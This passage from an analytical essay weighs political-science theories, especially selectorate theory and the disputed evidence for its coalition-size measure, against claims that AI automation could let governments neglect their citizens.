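MacInnes and co-authors give bronze and iron as an example. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot warriors had bronze weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many foot soldiers, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Carvalho describes a similar change much later in Japan, where the samurai, despite their skill, were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles and soon lost their place in society. If machines replaced soldiers, military power would again depend on expensive equipment that few people control.

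Such examples are persuasive but easy to choose after the fact. The kings of Assyria also commanded large armies with iron weapons, and they remained autocrats. Competition doesn't always reward freedom either. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, credits the success of territorial states over other forms of organization partly to how they organized their economies, for example with standard weights and measures, which went along with a greater capacity to wage war. But a state can standardize its measures while treating its people in almost any way.

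In Duvenaud's argument, a state's need for its people protects them only if good treatment makes them more useful and competition puts states that treat them badly at a disadvantage. North Korea needs its farmers and soldiers as much as any country does, yet it treats them terribly. Duvenaud uses the country as an example of how little control people can have over a state. North Korea is much poorer than South Korea but has survived since 1948, so the consequences of bad treatment can be slow to arrive.

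If AI replaced human labor, educating and freeing people would no longer make a country more productive, so treating them well would no longer make it stronger. Duvenaud goes further and expects countries that let people take part in government to be at a disadvantage. If citizens lived on a basic income, he says, political activism would be their only way to get ahead. Governments would keep changing direction depending on which group was winning, and those that took power away from their citizens would be more stable.

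This may exaggerate the problem. Pensioners already live partly on state payments and campaign to protect them, and democracies cope. Supporting people might also become fairly cheap. Consumer spending is about 70 percent of US GDP, so if AI made the economy ten times as large, keeping everyone at today's standard of living would take about 7 percent of it. But a rival that invested that 7 percent instead would grow faster, and the gap could become large over several decades. Drago and Laine respond similarly to people who expect abundance to end the problem, arguing that neither competition nor greed has a natural stopping point.

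How much this matters depends on how intense the competition is. Foreign conquerors have very rarely eliminated a recognized state since 1945, and countries have tended to adopt new technology faster when power was less concentrated among them. If AI put one country far ahead of the rest, it would face less competitive pressure, and how it treated its citizens would depend on who controlled it. Drago and Laine consider this outcome unlikely and warn that nobody could correct a dominant power that became corrupt.

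Incentives are also only part of their explanation for why states came to treat people better. They mention Enlightenment ideas, and the greater wealth and better technology that made it possible to help the poor. AI would probably increase that wealth. Its effect on people's values is much harder to predict, and those values could keep a government decent for some time after its incentives had changed.

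The table matches common AI-risk claims to the theories that support them best.

| Claim about AI | Theory that fits best | What the outcome depends on | What the claim still has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments will listen less to citizens whose taxes and military service they no longer need | Bargaining (Tilly, Levi) | How much citizens can withhold | Why citizens would lose rights they already have |
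| AI companies will gain political influence as they pay more of the taxes | Bargaining (Tilly, Levi) | How hard the companies are to tax without their consent | Why governments could not simply force them to pay |
| A basic income is no substitute for political power | Revolution (Acemoglu and Robinson) | How often people can threaten to revolt | Why voters could not protect the payments |
| Governments will cut welfare once they can defeat any uprising | Revolution (Acemoglu and Robinson) | Whether a revolt could succeed | Why elections would not prevent the cuts |
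| Countries that keep people in charge will fall behind | Competition (Morris, MacInnes and co-authors) | Strength against rival states | That free societies will be weaker and that rivals will punish weakness |
| Governments will close schools once they no longer need educated workers | Competition, but not Paglayan's account of schooling | Whether education makes the state stronger | Why governments that use schools to teach obedience would close them |
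| Governments that live on AI income will neglect their people | Rentier-state research, and selectorate theory where W is small | Where revenue comes from, and the size of W | That AI income works like oil income |
| A dictator who needs fewer supporters will spend less on the public | Selectorate theory | The size of W | That AI will reduce W |

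## How good the evidence for selectorate theory is

One claim in AI-risk writing is that a dictator who needs fewer supporters will spend less on the public, and selectorate theory fits this claim better than rival theories do. In *The Logic of Political Survival*, Bueno de Mesquita, Smith, Siverson and Morrow supported the general pattern with data from many countries. They found that countries with larger winning coalitions (W) had faster growth, longer lives, cleaner water and higher literacy. Critics have mainly asked whether coalition size or democracy explains this pattern.

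### Measuring a group that nobody can count

The four authors estimated W, the number of supporters a ruler cannot do without, from a country's institutions, because rulers don't publish lists of these supporters. Their index gives a government one point if the military does not rule, one if the chief executive faces some competition for office, one if people without a hereditary claim can hold that office, and one if political groups compete freely. The total is divided by four, which gives five possible values from 0 to 1, while their measure of the selectorate (S) has only three.

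Most of these ingredients come from the same project as the Polity index of democracy, so W unsurprisingly rises and falls with democracy. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, put the correlation at 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between W and W/S, so nobody can tell from these data whether a ruler benefits from having few supporters or many people who could replace those supporters, although the theory treats the two very differently.

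The overlap with democracy matters for AI. If good schools come from free elections rather than from the number of supporters a leader needs, then replacing soldiers and officials with machines harms the public only where it also ends free elections. But if the number of supporters matters, a dictator who cuts her coalition from 100 people to 10 will also neglect the public more. Researchers cannot test this with the index, because such a cut need not change any of its four components.

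### The dispute over the statistics

The four authors knew that readers would suspect W was democracy under another name. They tried to rule this out by including democracy in their regressions, but first they removed the part of it that W and S could predict. Clarke and Stone showed that this step defeated the purpose of including democracy. An ordinary regression attributes the variation that W and democracy share to neither variable, but the four authors' method attributed all of it to W, exactly as if they had left democracy out.

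They had treated income in the same way, and the result for savings shows how much difference this could make. In the original analysis of 3,942 observations, moving from the smallest coalition to the largest went with a savings rate 12.64 points higher. Clarke and Stone traced this to two errors. Wrongly crediting W with the effect of income had added 23.04 points, and doing the same with democracy had subtracted 7.82. Without these errors, the estimate is

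12.64 − 23.04 + 7.82 = −2.58,

which is too close to zero to be statistically significant. For government spending, the estimate changed from 2.32 to −4.47, so larger coalitions went with less spending, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

Clarke and Stone repeated this for 70 estimates from the book's two main empirical chapters. In 28 cases the effect was no longer significant, and in another five it was significant but changed sign. The original method exaggerated the effect in 64 of the 70. For example, the book claimed that people under the largest coalitions live almost 13.5 years longer than people under the smallest. Clarke and Stone found this more than four times too large, so the difference is a little over three years at most. A few results became stronger, including those for trade, investment and the number of doctors.

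In private correspondence, the four authors defended their method by arguing that democracy is itself a result of W. That view is reasonable, and it might justify crediting W with the shared part. But then the regressions could not also show that W matters independently of democracy, as the book repeatedly said they did.

Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008), in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, accepted the criticism of the method but not the conclusion. They ran new tests without the faulty step, controlling for elements of democracy that are not part of W. W had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public and private goods. It explained more than the other elements of democracy did for 25 of the 31.

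These results are much more useful than the original ones, but they depend on where one draws the line between W and democracy. The index gives points for competition over the top office and between political groups, which most people would call democracy. Morrow and his co-authors count both as coalition size. Their results show that competition for power is correlated with better public services, but not that the number of supporters is the reason.

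Clarke and Stone allowed that the theory might be right and the data too crude to show it. They also tested the theory with another measure of W/S, from a book by the political scientist G. Bingham Powell. Ten results contradicted the theory, 17 were not significant and two supported it. But Powell's book is about elections in democracies, so the test provides little evidence about dictators.

### Small coalitions that help the public

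Many of the AI arguments concern dictators, and the evidence on dictators has further problems. Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson reviewed the theory's use for authoritarian politics in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (2015). They doubted that S and W mean much in countries without working rules of succession, and argued that the flawed measurement of both undermines the book's central findings on how long rulers survive. They also thought the theory's assumptions made the idea of a selectorate less useful than it had been in earlier work on authoritarian states, and concluded that the theory is "a blunt instrument" for understanding authoritarian rule.

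*Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, an earlier chapter by Gallagher and Hanson (2013), gives an example of the problem. They say that if selectorate theory were right, Communist countries would resemble North Korea, where a narrow elite represses everyone else and does little for their welfare. But China and Vietnam, which are also one-party states with narrow elites, have grown quickly and greatly reduced poverty. South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore had grown quickly under narrow elites before them.

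Selectorate theory predicts that growth will vary a lot under small coalitions, so it can accommodate a few successes, but so many in one region look less like luck. Gallagher and Hanson explain them by who belongs to the coalition. The basic model gives everyone in the selectorate the same preferences, so only the coalition's size matters. In practice, ten supporters who own factories may want good roads and workers who can read, while ten who own mines may want neither.

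Who a ruler's supporters are could matter even more if AI left the ruler with very few of them. The preferences of ten people who control data centers may not average out the way those of ten million voters largely do. The ten might insist on a reliable power grid, which would also serve the public, but care nothing about schools.

### Supporters who survive a ruler's fall

The loyalty norm depends on supporters' fear that they will lose their place if the ruler falls. The political scientist Jessica Weeks disputes this in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), arguing that members of a small coalition often have power of their own, based on seniority or competence, and can expect to keep it under a new ruler.

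Egypt supports Weeks's objection. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith themselves note that senior officers, including Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, found a place in the new regime after an uprising brought down Hosni Mubarak in 2011. Cuba and North Korea, where new leaders discarded people who had helped them, count against it. The objection therefore probably applies most where an army or party has its own rules for promotion, and least where everyone owes his position to the ruler.

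If Weeks is right, loyalty costs more than the theory implies. In the simplified formula, a ruler with 10 supporters and a selectorate of 1,000 spends 10.1 percent of her budget on them, because a defector has only a 1 percent chance of a later place. If each supporter instead has an 80 percent chance of keeping his position under any ruler, she has to spend

(1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 35.7 percent.

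The people who run an automated army could be in either position. An engineer whose skills every ruler needs resembles Weeks's generals, but a relative the dictator has trusted with the passwords does not.

### Newer measures

In *A new indicator of coalition size*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) replaced the old index with one built from V-Dem, a project in which country experts rate political institutions. The new index is an average of four ratings, and they also used it in their study of coups and revolutions. It takes thousands of values instead of five, so it can distinguish between dictatorships that scored the same on the old index.

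Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared their new measure of W with eight common measures of regime type on 30 measures of what governments provide. In general, the new W fitted the data better, across all countries and among dictatorships or democracies alone. The result for dictatorships is the most relevant to AI, because differences in democracy are smaller there and so are less likely to explain it. But Bueno de Mesquita and Smith chose the four ratings behind the new W themselves from V-Dem's large collection, and a test by researchers with no stake in the theory would carry more weight.

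The new W also still measures institutions. When Bueno de Mesquita and Smith studied how leaders respond to threats, they repeated the analysis with the Polity democracy score and got similar results. They treat this as a sign that their findings are robust, but it also means that replacing W with democracy makes little difference, which was the original complaint.

Some researchers have tried to measure the supporters more directly. Bormann and Hug, in *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid*, add up the population shares of the ethnic groups represented in power. This counts people, but it includes every member of a group even if only a few of its leaders have influence.

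Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues (2025) made a much larger effort in *Behind the Throne*, using ratings from about 1,000 experts on roughly 2,000 regimes between 1789 and 2020. The experts judged which social groups both supported each regime and could seriously endanger it by withdrawing that support, and how large those groups were combined. Among autocracies, differences in institutions explained only part of the variation in the groups' combined size. Knutsen and his co-authors conclude that using institutions as a proxy for coalition size, as both versions of W do, introduces considerable error.

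Expert judgment has limits too. One in four experts did not think the army belonged to the coalition behind Mobutu Sese Seko's regime in Zaire in 1980. Experts were evenly divided on the same question for Saudi Arabia in 1997.

Knutsen and colleagues also found that the coalitions behind autocracies grew during the twentieth century, even without competitive elections. Over the modern period, the urban working and middle classes gained influence while rural elites lost it. The urban classes were also becoming more important to the economy, so this gives some support to AI writers who think political influence follows economic importance. But it doesn't show that these classes would lose their influence if their work lost its value.

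The same data can help test whether having fewer supporters makes a ruler safer. *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen, 2026) reports that regimes with larger and more varied coalitions last longer, including among autocracies. An otherwise average regime with one supporting group has about a 10 percent chance of collapsing in the following year, compared with less than 4 percent for a regime with ten or more. If those rates stayed constant, about 35 percent of regimes with one supporting group would survive a decade, compared with at least 66 percent of those with ten or more.

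Selectorate theory is about leaders, so this finding does not directly contradict it. A democracy can replace its leader every four years and last for centuries. But in a dictatorship the ruler and the regime often fall together, so the finding casts doubt on the advice that dictators should keep their coalitions small. Kiflemariam and Knutsen also say that narrow coalitions make coups more likely, but in the estimates they present, a larger coalition lowers the risk of uprisings and not of coups. *Coups* (2025), an article that extends selectorate theory, predicts coups where the coalition is near the size its members like least, which is small or intermediate.

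### Rulers unlike any in the data

All of these studies describe states run by people. Even the rulers with the smallest coalitions had thousands of soldiers, officials and workers outside the coalition who could strike, desert or do their jobs badly. Estimates of how much such a ruler provided include whatever she spent on keeping those people healthy and willing to work. A ruler with a machine workforce could save that money, so the estimates probably overstate how much she would provide.

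But machines might also make public goods cheaper. In the earlier worked example, a leader with a revenue of 1,100 and 10 supporters buys one unit of the public good at a price of 100. If the price falls to 10 while private goods cost the same, she buys 55 units. Even with a single supporter she would buy 10, as many as the leader with 1,000 supporters bought at the old price. We can't learn from any past government which of these changes would be larger.

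The scales also don't capture the case that AI writers fear, a ruler without supporters. On the 2022 scale, a W of 0 is the score of the most closed government on record. If that government replaced its whole army and bureaucracy with machines, none of its four ratings would have to change and W would still be 0, so researchers who relied on this measure could miss the replacement.

The formal model covers a W of exactly zero, but its result there is uninformative. A leader loses office only if fewer than W members of her coalition choose her. That can't happen when W is zero, so she is safe by definition and has the whole budget to herself. The theory doesn't predict whether she would spend it on hospitals, palaces or something else. That would depend on her character, which the theory deliberately leaves out. The record of rulers who needed supporters is also a poor guide to her character.

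Reassuring claims have the same problem. The finding that no country with a large enough coalition has ever had a successful coup comes from countries where soldiers could refuse to take part. Pensioners keep their benefits by voting, but in countries where other people work and pay taxes. Neither fact shows how a democracy would fare if hardly anyone earned a living and machines enforced the law.

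| Borrowed claim | Within the observed range? | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small coalitions go with fewer public goods | Yes | The pattern is common, but coalition size is hard to separate from democracy |
| Fewer supporters make a ruler safer | Yes, down to the smallest coalitions on record | Mixed, and early data cannot separate W from W/S |
| Income that needs few workers lets rulers neglect people | Partly, through oil states | Disputed, and oil states still need soldiers and officials |
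| A ruler with obedient machines needs almost nobody | No | None from past governments |
| Elections would still protect citizens who earn nothing | No, if this applies to nearly everyone | Pensioners are only a partial precedent |
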